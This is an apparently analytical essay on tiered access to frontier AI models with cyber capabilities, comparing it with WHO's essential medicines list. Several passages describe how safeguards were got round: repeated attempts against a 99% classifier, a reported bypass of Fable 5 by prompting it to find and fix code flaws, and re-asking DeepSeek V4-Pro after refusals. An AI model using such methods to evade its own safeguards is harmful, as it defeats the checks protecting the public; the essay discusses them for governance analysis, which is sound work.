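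Attackers can make safeguards less effective without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the American government restricted exports of Fable 5 three days after its launch, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". Even a 1% failure rate can matter to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. In practice attempts are not independent, and 100 of them would give Anthropic's monitors many chances to notice.

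Safeguards also improve. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If that holds in ordinary use, some people who needed special access in September may not need it now.

### Vulnerability discovery in Fable 5.1

Anthropic moved one task from restricted to general access in September 2026. Fable 5 had blocked most searches for software vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 lets any user search for them in source code, the text that programmers write, but still blocks searches of compiled binaries, the versions of programs that computers run. It also does not let general users develop exploits, as Anthropic confirmed in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

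Anthropic divided the task this way because a company defending its own product has the source code, while an attacker often has only the binary. The rule is imperfect, since anyone can read the source code of open-source software and some honest researchers study binaries. But a classifier can tell source code from a binary much more easily than it can judge a user's intentions.

The underlying model was no less dangerous than before. In another test, Anthropic gave its models starting points in 228 open-source projects and asked them to find a flaw and work towards an exploit.

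| Model | Attempts in which it found a flaw | Full control of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 5 at exploiting them. Opus 5 already let general users search source code, so Fable 5.1 probably gave the public little new ability to find flaws. Letting everyone develop exploits would have added much more.

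This change of tier differs from most of WHO's transfers between lists. When a drug becomes simpler to give, clinics need less to use it. A programmer who uses Fable 5.1 to find a flaw still needs someone to confirm and repair it, as with Fable 5. Anthropic changed its judgement of the danger to outsiders, but honest users need the same infrastructure as before. An AI list that used a single tier for both danger and infrastructure would record the change as if the task had become easier.

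The move was also quick. In June, the American government was worried about a technique that involved prompting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit one. By 1 September, Anthropic was offering part of that ability to everyone as a feature.

Some customers also got Mythos 5.1 in a narrower form through Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches for a person to review. Any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security without approval for direct access to Mythos. The product is a little like a pre-filled syringe, because the manufacturer has already limited what the user can do with the contents.

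### Daybreak Blue and newer models

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue approval covers defensive security work, but its effect depends on the model. The table shows the rules OpenAI now publishes for its general models. "Reduced refusals" means the model declines fewer security requests.

| Model | With Blue approval only | With Red approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
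| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |

For the models in the middle row, a user with Blue can get fewer refusals if the organisation also has Red approval. For the GPT-6.2 models, Red itself must be switched on for each request.

A security analyst with Blue approval may find that GPT-6 Sol helps with a piece of malware but GPT-6.2 Sol refuses, even though the analyst's identity, employer and skills have not changed. OpenAI probably wants more evidence about the user because loosening safeguards on a stronger model carries more risk, in which case the same approval will allow users to do less as models improve.

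In September, GPT-6 Astra was far more useful for proving that a flaw was real when it ran with Daybreak Blue. An entry written then would have listed Blue approval as the requirement for this work. That entry would already be wrong, because a team with only Blue approval now gets standard safeguards on Astra.

Blue customers still get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but developers retire old models. OpenAI will remove the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move to a newer model before then. If it retires GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna under the same rules, a Blue approval will be much less useful. Independent researchers would be the worst affected, since they generally can't apply for Red.

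When a manufacturer brings out a stronger tablet, doctors can usually prescribe the existing one as freely as before. WHO would assess the new strength separately and leave the old entry in place, and pharmacies could keep selling the old tablet for decades. OpenAI also decides separately for each model, but customers can keep using an old model only if OpenAI keeps it running.

### How open weights end a restriction

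Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer enforce safeguards on their copies. Safeguards on recent open models did little to hinder the UK's AI Security Institute when it tested them. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. The institute concludes that publishing the weights of a highly capable cyber model creates a permanent risk of misuse.

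Open weights are also the closest thing in AI to a fixed medicine. The institute notes that they give users a dependable base that the provider cannot change or withdraw. A hospital could test one copy, keep it for five years and know that nobody had altered it. A hosted model lacks this stability because its developer still controls it.

Restricting access to a model such as Mythos can become much less effective even without a leak, because another company may release a similar model, and anyone refused access could use that instead. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes its early restricted access as time for defenders to find and repair flaws before similar models spread.

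Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity between open-weight models and the closed frontier at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, based on the score of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber tests. AISI's tests in July put the gap at four to seven months for the models then available, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

These figures come from different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap grew again after July. They are also averages over many skills. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short, separate tasks but nearly seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company network, which required a long chain of steps.

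Access to GLM-5.3 appears to have been restricted for nine weeks at most. Axios reported that in August Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By 16 October Epoch AI was listing the model as open-weight.

GLM-5.3's strength is open to dispute. It scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, but Anthropic had dropped that test from its system card because the best models score too high for it to separate them. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both. It can still do real damage. In research Epoch AI published in October, the model used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

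CAISI, an AI testing centre in the American government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore goes too far in concluding that open models have made it pointless to argue about restricting closed ones. A six-month delay is worth having if defenders use it to repair their software, but worth much less if they only lengthen their list of unrepaired flaws.

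### Six months against two years

WHO's interval between editions is 24 months. If the gap between closed and open models stays the same, the number of gaps that fit between two editions is:

- 24 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4, if open models are seven months behind;
- 24 ÷ 6 = 4, if they are six months behind.

AISI's lower estimate of four months would raise the number to six.

Suppose a committee places a new hacking capability in its upper tier and publishes the list on the day a developer first achieves it. Open-weight models would catch up after six or seven months. The entry would then remain for another 17 or 18 months, while people could avoid its conditions by downloading a model without them. Over the same two years, the best closed models would advance by three or four times their current lead over open models.

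WHO's procedure alone takes about ten months from the application deadline to the new list, which is longer than the gap between closed and open models. A capability that only closed models had when someone applied to list it could be in open models before the list came out.

Capabilities also grow quickly between editions. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the longest tasks models can complete would grow from three hours to about 55 in 24 months. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but a committee could not safely assume that a model two years later would need the same supervision.

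Some parts of an entry would still be useful after open weights became available. A condition that protects outsiders from a dishonest user becomes mostly ineffective once that user has another source, but advice that protects an honest user from mistakes still helps, and may matter more because no developer is watching. A security team that downloads GLM-5.3 to test exploits needs an isolated network at least as much as one that uses Mythos.

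### Listing by version

The simplest way to keep an AI list current is to name the exact model version in each entry. Developers already do this. For example, Anthropic specifies that its three tiers of cyber access begin with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A new version would then have no tier until somebody assessed it, and nobody could apply old test results to it by accident.

This method would miss changes made within a version or to its access rules. Anthropic made five important changes in the five months after launching Fable 5, and only two came with a new version.

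| 2026 | Change | New version of Fable |
|---|---|---|
| July | Fable 5 returns with a classifier against the known bypass | No |
| August | Biology filters divert far fewer questions | No |
| September | General users may search source code for flaws | Yes, 5.1 |
| October | Cyber access moves from one level to three | No |
| November | Safeguards block fewer requests in early tests | Yes, 5.2 |

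Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic relaxed the model's biology filters in August but still barred work in virology and toxicology. An entry for "Fable 5" would have looked the same before and after the change. A committee could also record a version number for the safeguards, but only if developers published one. It would also need to specify the tools and the token budget, because users can change those without telling anyone.

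### Expiry dates

Manufacturers put an expiry date on a medicine because it decays at a rate they can measure. A committee could similarly let each AI entry lapse after a set time unless someone renewed it. This would force a review even if nobody had noticed a change, and it would remove forgotten entries.

An AI entry has no measurable rate of decay, so any expiry date would be a guess. The gap between closed and open models suggests six months for cybersecurity entries, but a six-month entry written for Fable 5 at its launch on 9 June would have expired on 9 December, after all five changes in the table. The government learned of the first bypass within three days, and an expiry date short enough to catch it would require almost continuous review.

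Expiry can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If a renewal is late, a hospital might lose a tool it uses to defend its network, much as clozapine patients lost access to the drug when paperwork failed. A safer rule would keep the entry in force for existing users, with a visible warning that its evidence was old, unless there was a specific sign of danger.

### Retesting after a trigger

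A committee could instead order a new test whenever something important changed. The triggers might include:

- new weights or further training;
- a change to the safeguards;
- a new tool, or a much larger token budget;
- a newly discovered way round the safeguards;
- an open-weight model that matches the restricted capability.

Under this approach, a change to a filter would require testing only the filter, and the committee could leave the rest of the entry alone. Toh and Jain suggest that, during the waiting period, a system not yet shown to be safe should go provisionally into the next tier up. That is sensible for a new attack capability, but users of an ordinary coding tool could lose useful access because a laboratory hadn't had time to test it.

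Someone has to notice the trigger, and often only the developer can. Customers may suspect that a model has changed, as Fable's customers did in July, without knowing whether the weights or a filter changed. An attacker who finds a new bypass has good reason to keep it secret. Ten updates could also each be too minor to require a test and still add up to a large change.

The test must also be hard enough to show improvement. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of its attempts on the Firefox test, so a model twice as good at attacking browsers could gain at most two percentage points. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5.1 reached the top score on a test of how many harmful cyber requests they flag. A committee that relied on either test would need to replace it before the next review, and could not then compare new results directly with old ones.

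### Change control plans

American regulators already have a procedure for medical devices that contain changing AI. Congress gave the FDA the power to approve predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

1. It describes the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
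2. It sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, including the results that the new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan could allow the update only if the retrained software still found at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to keep the old version.

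This would suit planned changes to safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic could have promised to narrow its biology filters once they wrongly diverted far fewer health questions and still caught a stated share of dangerous requests. Biologists would have known what they were waiting for, and an outside reviewer could have checked the August results against a standard the company set before seeing them.

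The method works less well for changes in the model itself, because a developer often can't predict what further training will do. Z.ai called the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3 "emergent" in the title of its announcement. A plan to improve the model's coding might have included tests of coding but not of hacking. The FDA can tell when an update to a brain scan program goes beyond the program's one intended use, but a general model has thousands of uses, and an update that improves one may make another more dangerous.

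A change control plan also binds only the company that submits it. It would not cover a customer who connects the model to new tools, an attacker who finds a new way to bypass its safeguards, or a rival that publishes its own model's weights. To account for rivals' releases, the committee would have to keep testing open models that nobody had applied to list, and remove a restriction from an entry once it no longer kept the capability from anyone.

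## Who decides, and who is left without access

Nobody has yet set up a committee to sort AI capabilities into tiers. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may use their restricted models, and in June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's choices for more than two weeks. WHO's committee cannot control clinics in this way because its list is only advice. The committee also has weaknesses that an AI committee modelled on it could share.

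### Criticisms of WHO's committee

WHO's committee takes public applications, decides in private and publishes its reasons. Its members must report conflicts of interest, and WHO's director-general must approve their recommendations. *WHO shapes priorities for medicines?* (Jenei, Glaus and Vokinger) identified 166 people who served as members or advisers between 1977 and 2023, more than half of them from low- and middle-income countries.

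The applicants are a much narrower group. Of 700 medicines proposed from 2003 to 2023, applicants in high-income countries proposed 687 (98.1%). Applicants in Switzerland accounted for 43%, because WHO and many other international organisations have their headquarters there. Such organisations often know poorer countries well, so applicants may be less removed from patients than these figures suggest. But the committee can judge only the medicines that somebody proposes, and Jenei and colleagues warn that a disease without an organised group advocating for it may get no application.

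Drug companies proposed 75 of the 700 medicines, and the committee recommended 36 of them (48%), a much lower rate than the 87% for non-governmental organisations (138 of 159). Companies also have other ways to exert influence. *The Political Economy of the World Health Organization Model Lists* (Jenei 2025, *Milbank Quarterly*) draws on interviews with 29 people who had dealt with the list. One industry participant described lobbying national governments whenever a WHO decision went against the company's interests.

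Jenei mainly criticizes WHO for never explicitly stating whom the list is for. In 1977 it was a list of affordable medicines for developing countries. After the 2001 reform, committees began to add expensive, patented medicines that also matter to rich countries. The people who shape the list now disagree about whether it should serve poor countries or everyone, which leads to inconsistent decisions. Up to 2023, for example, committees had accepted certain immunotherapies for melanoma but had refused, because of cost, to list the same drugs for lung cancer, which is much more common.

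WHO also gives the list few resources. At the time of the study, two full-time employees and a few consultants updated it, advised applicants and helped countries with their own lists. Between 2015 and 2018, nearly 90% of their department's budget came from voluntary contributions, which donors can reserve for activities they choose. WHO has little data on whether listing a medicine improves access to it. In 2015 it tried to find out from commercial sales figures, but never published the results because it could not agree on terms with the company that owned the data.

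Jenei once worked for WHO as a consultant on the list, and nearly half of the interviewees came from international organisations. The interviews are good evidence of what insiders think, but they can't show how often outside pressure changes a decision. In one documented case, in 2005, the committee recommended two drugs for medical abortion, and the director-general added a note limiting the recommendation to countries where abortion is legal. Jenei also sees an advantage in the list's vague purpose, because governments with different aims can all support the list.

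### Decisions by developers

AI developers write the rules for their own products. Anthropic tells approved customers of its Cyber Verification Program that it "may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" of access. A hospital can go on prescribing a medicine after WHO removes it from its list, but the security team loses Mythos as soon as Anthropic withdraws it, even though no outside committee takes part in Anthropic's decision.

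A developer needs some of this freedom. When it sees signs that someone has stolen an account, it has to close the account immediately, and a detailed public explanation might help the thief. But the freedom would also let a company favour a large customer or exclude a competitor, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest cyber tier with the US government, so access for an electricity company outside the US depends on both an American company and the American government.

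### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order that invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before anyone else. Participation was voluntary, but the threshold for including a model was classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its security partners.

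On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

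After two weeks of talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that it could restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees could use the model too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only government-approved partners would get the first preview of GPT-5.6, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

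The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed access for its other partners at home and abroad. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small group of vetted organisations in September and let security teams apply for it through the expanded Cyber Verification Program in October. In November it added Mythos 5.2, for which life scientists can also apply.

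### The government's reasons and the objections

The administration feared that hostile actors could get around Fable's safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Amazon had reported a way to do so, and officials said Anthropic had failed to take the warning seriously. They also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

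The worry about China would help explain why the directive applied to foreigners, since an American criminal could use a method of bypassing safeguards just as well. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests another explanation, which is that export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available, and it works by nationality. On this view, the government was trying to make AI safer with the wrong tool and did not intend to cut off Europe.

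Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later tested the method in Amazon's report and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the one exploit that Fable had written. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but other researchers with Amazon's report could check it. If the finding is correct, the directive deprived defenders of two useful models and withheld very little from attackers.

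Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. But it warned that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop. The government could reply that officials can't wait for a complete investigation when a model might help someone attack a power grid. That is a good reason for a temporary suspension, but it doesn't explain why, by Anthropic's account, the government had given the company only verbal evidence of the bypass.

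RUSI accepts that some models deserve security attention and that restricting them in tiers can be reasonable. It objects to a few officials and companies deciding who gets access, on criteria that nobody else can see and with no clear way to appeal. It contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand information and evaluate models. It also warns that, without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse because the Defense Department had already declared it a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute over military uses of its models.

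RUSI also expects other countries to respond by building their own models or adopting Chinese ones. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* similarly notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and that American export controls can't restrict them. The suspension was too short to show how many customers would switch, but any foreign bank that relied on Fable now knows it can lose access to the model overnight.

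### Europe's wait for Mythos

Even before the directive, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks petitioning Anthropic for a place in Project Glasswing, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026). Meanwhile, IAPP reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to one of its new models. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic had agreed to admit ENISA (*Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026).

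The agency then had to satisfy Anthropic's security conditions. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source saying that the European side first needed a framework for secure access. By the time the two sides were due to meet on 18 June, the directive had barred foreigners from the model. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in *Anthropic Grants EU Cybersecurity Agency Access to Test Restricted Mythos 5 Model* that ENISA has since begun testing Mythos 5.

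ENISA represents some of the world's richest countries and could ask the Commission for help. A hospital network or a small bank in a poor country has much less influence and may have nobody with the time to fill in an application. Even if Anthropic applied the same conditions to everyone, these organisations would find them harder to meet.

### A positive list as a claim on investment

WHO's list is partly a statement of what governments should work towards. In 2003 Pierre Chirac of Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the list guides policymakers and doctors, and also signals to the world that a medicine must be made available. He called this second role the list's "symbolic function", according to Jenei. United Nations agencies for children and refugees also use the list to decide what to supply, according to *Concept of Essential Medicines and Rational Use in Public Health*.

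For a complementary medicine, the claim extends to the infrastructure it needs. If a health ministry accepts that clozapine is essential but only the capital has a laboratory that can do the required blood tests, patients elsewhere have a reason to ask for a laboratory, and their doctors can cite the listing when the ministry next sets its budget. Patients' groups already use listings this way. After WHO's committee accepted its application in 2023, the Multiple Sclerosis International Federation held a webinar on how to use the list to influence policymakers.

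How much such arguments achieve is uncertain. WHO added 12 HIV drugs to the list in 2002, and some of its staff believe that this concentrated the market on those drugs and drove down their prices. Jenei found that WHO had never properly tested this belief. People cite another study in support of it, but that study found large price increases for one type of insulin after listing. Listing also brings no funding, so a ministry that pays for an expensive medicine and the laboratory needed to use it may have to cut something else.

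AI access programmes exclude organisations that lack the required infrastructure. A water company without secure sign-in or trained testers fails the conditions for Anthropic's Red Team Access, and nobody has a duty to help it meet them. If AI capabilities were on a list like WHO's, the same gap would be a reason for a government, a donor or the developer to pay for training and equipment.

### Help for organisations that don't qualify

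Some existing schemes partly address this. Anthropic offers American state and local governments, including transit and port authorities, credits for using its models to find and repair software flaws. Hoodline (2026) reports that the programme is worth $15 million and that California and Texas are among the first participants. According to StateScoop, participating governments can also get weekly training and direct support from Anthropic's engineers. The programme is closer to building a laboratory than to giving away medicine, because the training remains useful after the credits run out. But it covers Anthropic's public models and is separate from Project Glasswing, so a port authority that completes it still has to qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's cheaper subscriptions for scientists similarly did not unlock the restricted biology capabilities.

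Small users have an easier route in cybersecurity. Independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and maintainers of open-source software can apply as individuals for Defense Access, which includes Mythos, but they have to pay for what they use. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a search that used 50 million input tokens and five million output tokens would cost $600. The same search would have cost $750 with Mythos 5 in June, and more than twice that with Mythos Preview. These sums are trivial for a bank, but a volunteer who maintains a free program may not be able to pay them every month.

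Another approach is to let people benefit from a restricted model without giving them direct access to it. Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, now does this with Mythos 5.2 for any company that has an Enterprise plan and someone to review the suggested fixes. Small organisations might also share one approved security team, as several clinics can send blood samples to the same laboratory.

These schemes mostly pay for the use of models or teach people to use them. It is unclear whether any developer also pays for the secure devices, isolated networks and qualified staff that an excluded organisation would need for approval. It is also unclear what help is available in poorer countries.

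### Access in exchange for rules

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, argues that poorer countries will not accept binding rules on AI unless they get access in return. The proposed rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm, leaving almost everything else to national governments. But 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take part in none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. If they are asked to sign rules written by the few countries that have frontier models, they may conclude that those countries are protecting their lead.

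Stauffacher uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and Article IV promised cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology in return. Many people in the Global South think richer countries kept this promise poorly, so Stauffacher wants AI access to be "real, funded, and early". Donors would pay for electricity, internet connections, computing and training together, because donated computers are useless without power and engineers. A health ministry has the same problem if it receives a complementary medicine but lacks the laboratory needed to use it.

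Stauffacher mostly has in mind access to open models and shared computing centres. These could help a country adapt AI to its own languages or health service, but would not give its banks access to a restricted model such as Mythos. The nuclear comparison is also weaker for cybersecurity. Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting nuclear material from a power station, but a defender and an attacker may both start by asking a model to find the same flaw. A service that returns only repairs, such as Claude Security, would be easier to share widely than the model behind it.

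There is a serious security case against wider access. When it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic argued that many adversaries, including criminals who could profit from attacks, would value the model's abilities and work hard to obtain them. Each new organisation gives them more accounts to steal and more employees to bribe. Suppose each of 50 well-protected organisations has a 1% chance per year of losing an account to an attacker. The expected rate is then one theft every two years. If a developer also admitted 150 organisations with weaker security and a 5% chance each, the expected rate would rise to eight thefts a year.

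Monitoring would limit the harm from some of these thefts, but the example shows why a developer can't waive its conditions for organisations that struggle to meet them. It is also a reason to help those organisations improve their security first, rather than keep them out indefinitely. Open-weight models are about six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, so attackers will eventually have similar tools, and an organisation that never qualified for access will have missed the chance to prepare.

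### An independent body to assign tiers

Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares several ways to assign tiers. Developers can assign them quickly, but without independent checks. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which have more authority but are crude and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would certify each tier against published tests. An international standards body would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet.

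Such a body might have handled the June dispute better. After the suspension, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It asks four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does the method work?
- How much effort does it take to turn the method into an attack?
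- How easily can other people find it?

On Anthropic's evidence, the method in Amazon's report would score low on the first two questions, because weaker models could do the same things and the bypass was narrow. It might score higher on the others, because it essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and the government knew about it within three days of the launch. With a published rule for combining the scores, both sides would have known whether a suspension was justified. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer Claude through their cloud services, so an outside body would be a more credible judge than the companies drafting the scale.

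An independent body would also need more than the two full-time employees who staff WHO's list, because two people could not test several frontier models a year. It would need access to models before their release, and RUSI notes that developers and evaluators have not agreed on how much access is adequate. It also could not wait two years between meetings. In an emergency, a government would probably have to act first and let the body review the decision within days.

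An international AI body would also depend on American cooperation, because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies. According to an editor's note to Jenei's article, the Trump administration withdrew the United States from WHO. WHO can still publish its list, and other countries can still use it. The AI body could also publish advice if the United States ignored it, but it could not make Anthropic give a foreign hospital access or stop the Commerce Department from blocking that access.

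The proposal is therefore more convincing for some tasks than others. An independent body could set the criteria for each tier, publish its reasons and hear appeals from rejected applicants. Developers would still have to approve individual users and close stolen accounts, because they hold the records and can act immediately. Work could begin before such a body exists. RUSI suggests that governments and developers first agree to publish what triggers a security review and what an organisation must do to become a trusted partner.

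The body's founders would also have to define its purpose, which WHO has never fully done for its list. If its only duty were to prevent misuse, the public would blame it for every attack that involved an approved user but would seldom hear about a hospital that was hacked because it had no access. Its members would have a strong incentive to refuse access. To counter this, the founders could require the body to report each year on who was excluded, why, and what it would cost to help them qualify.
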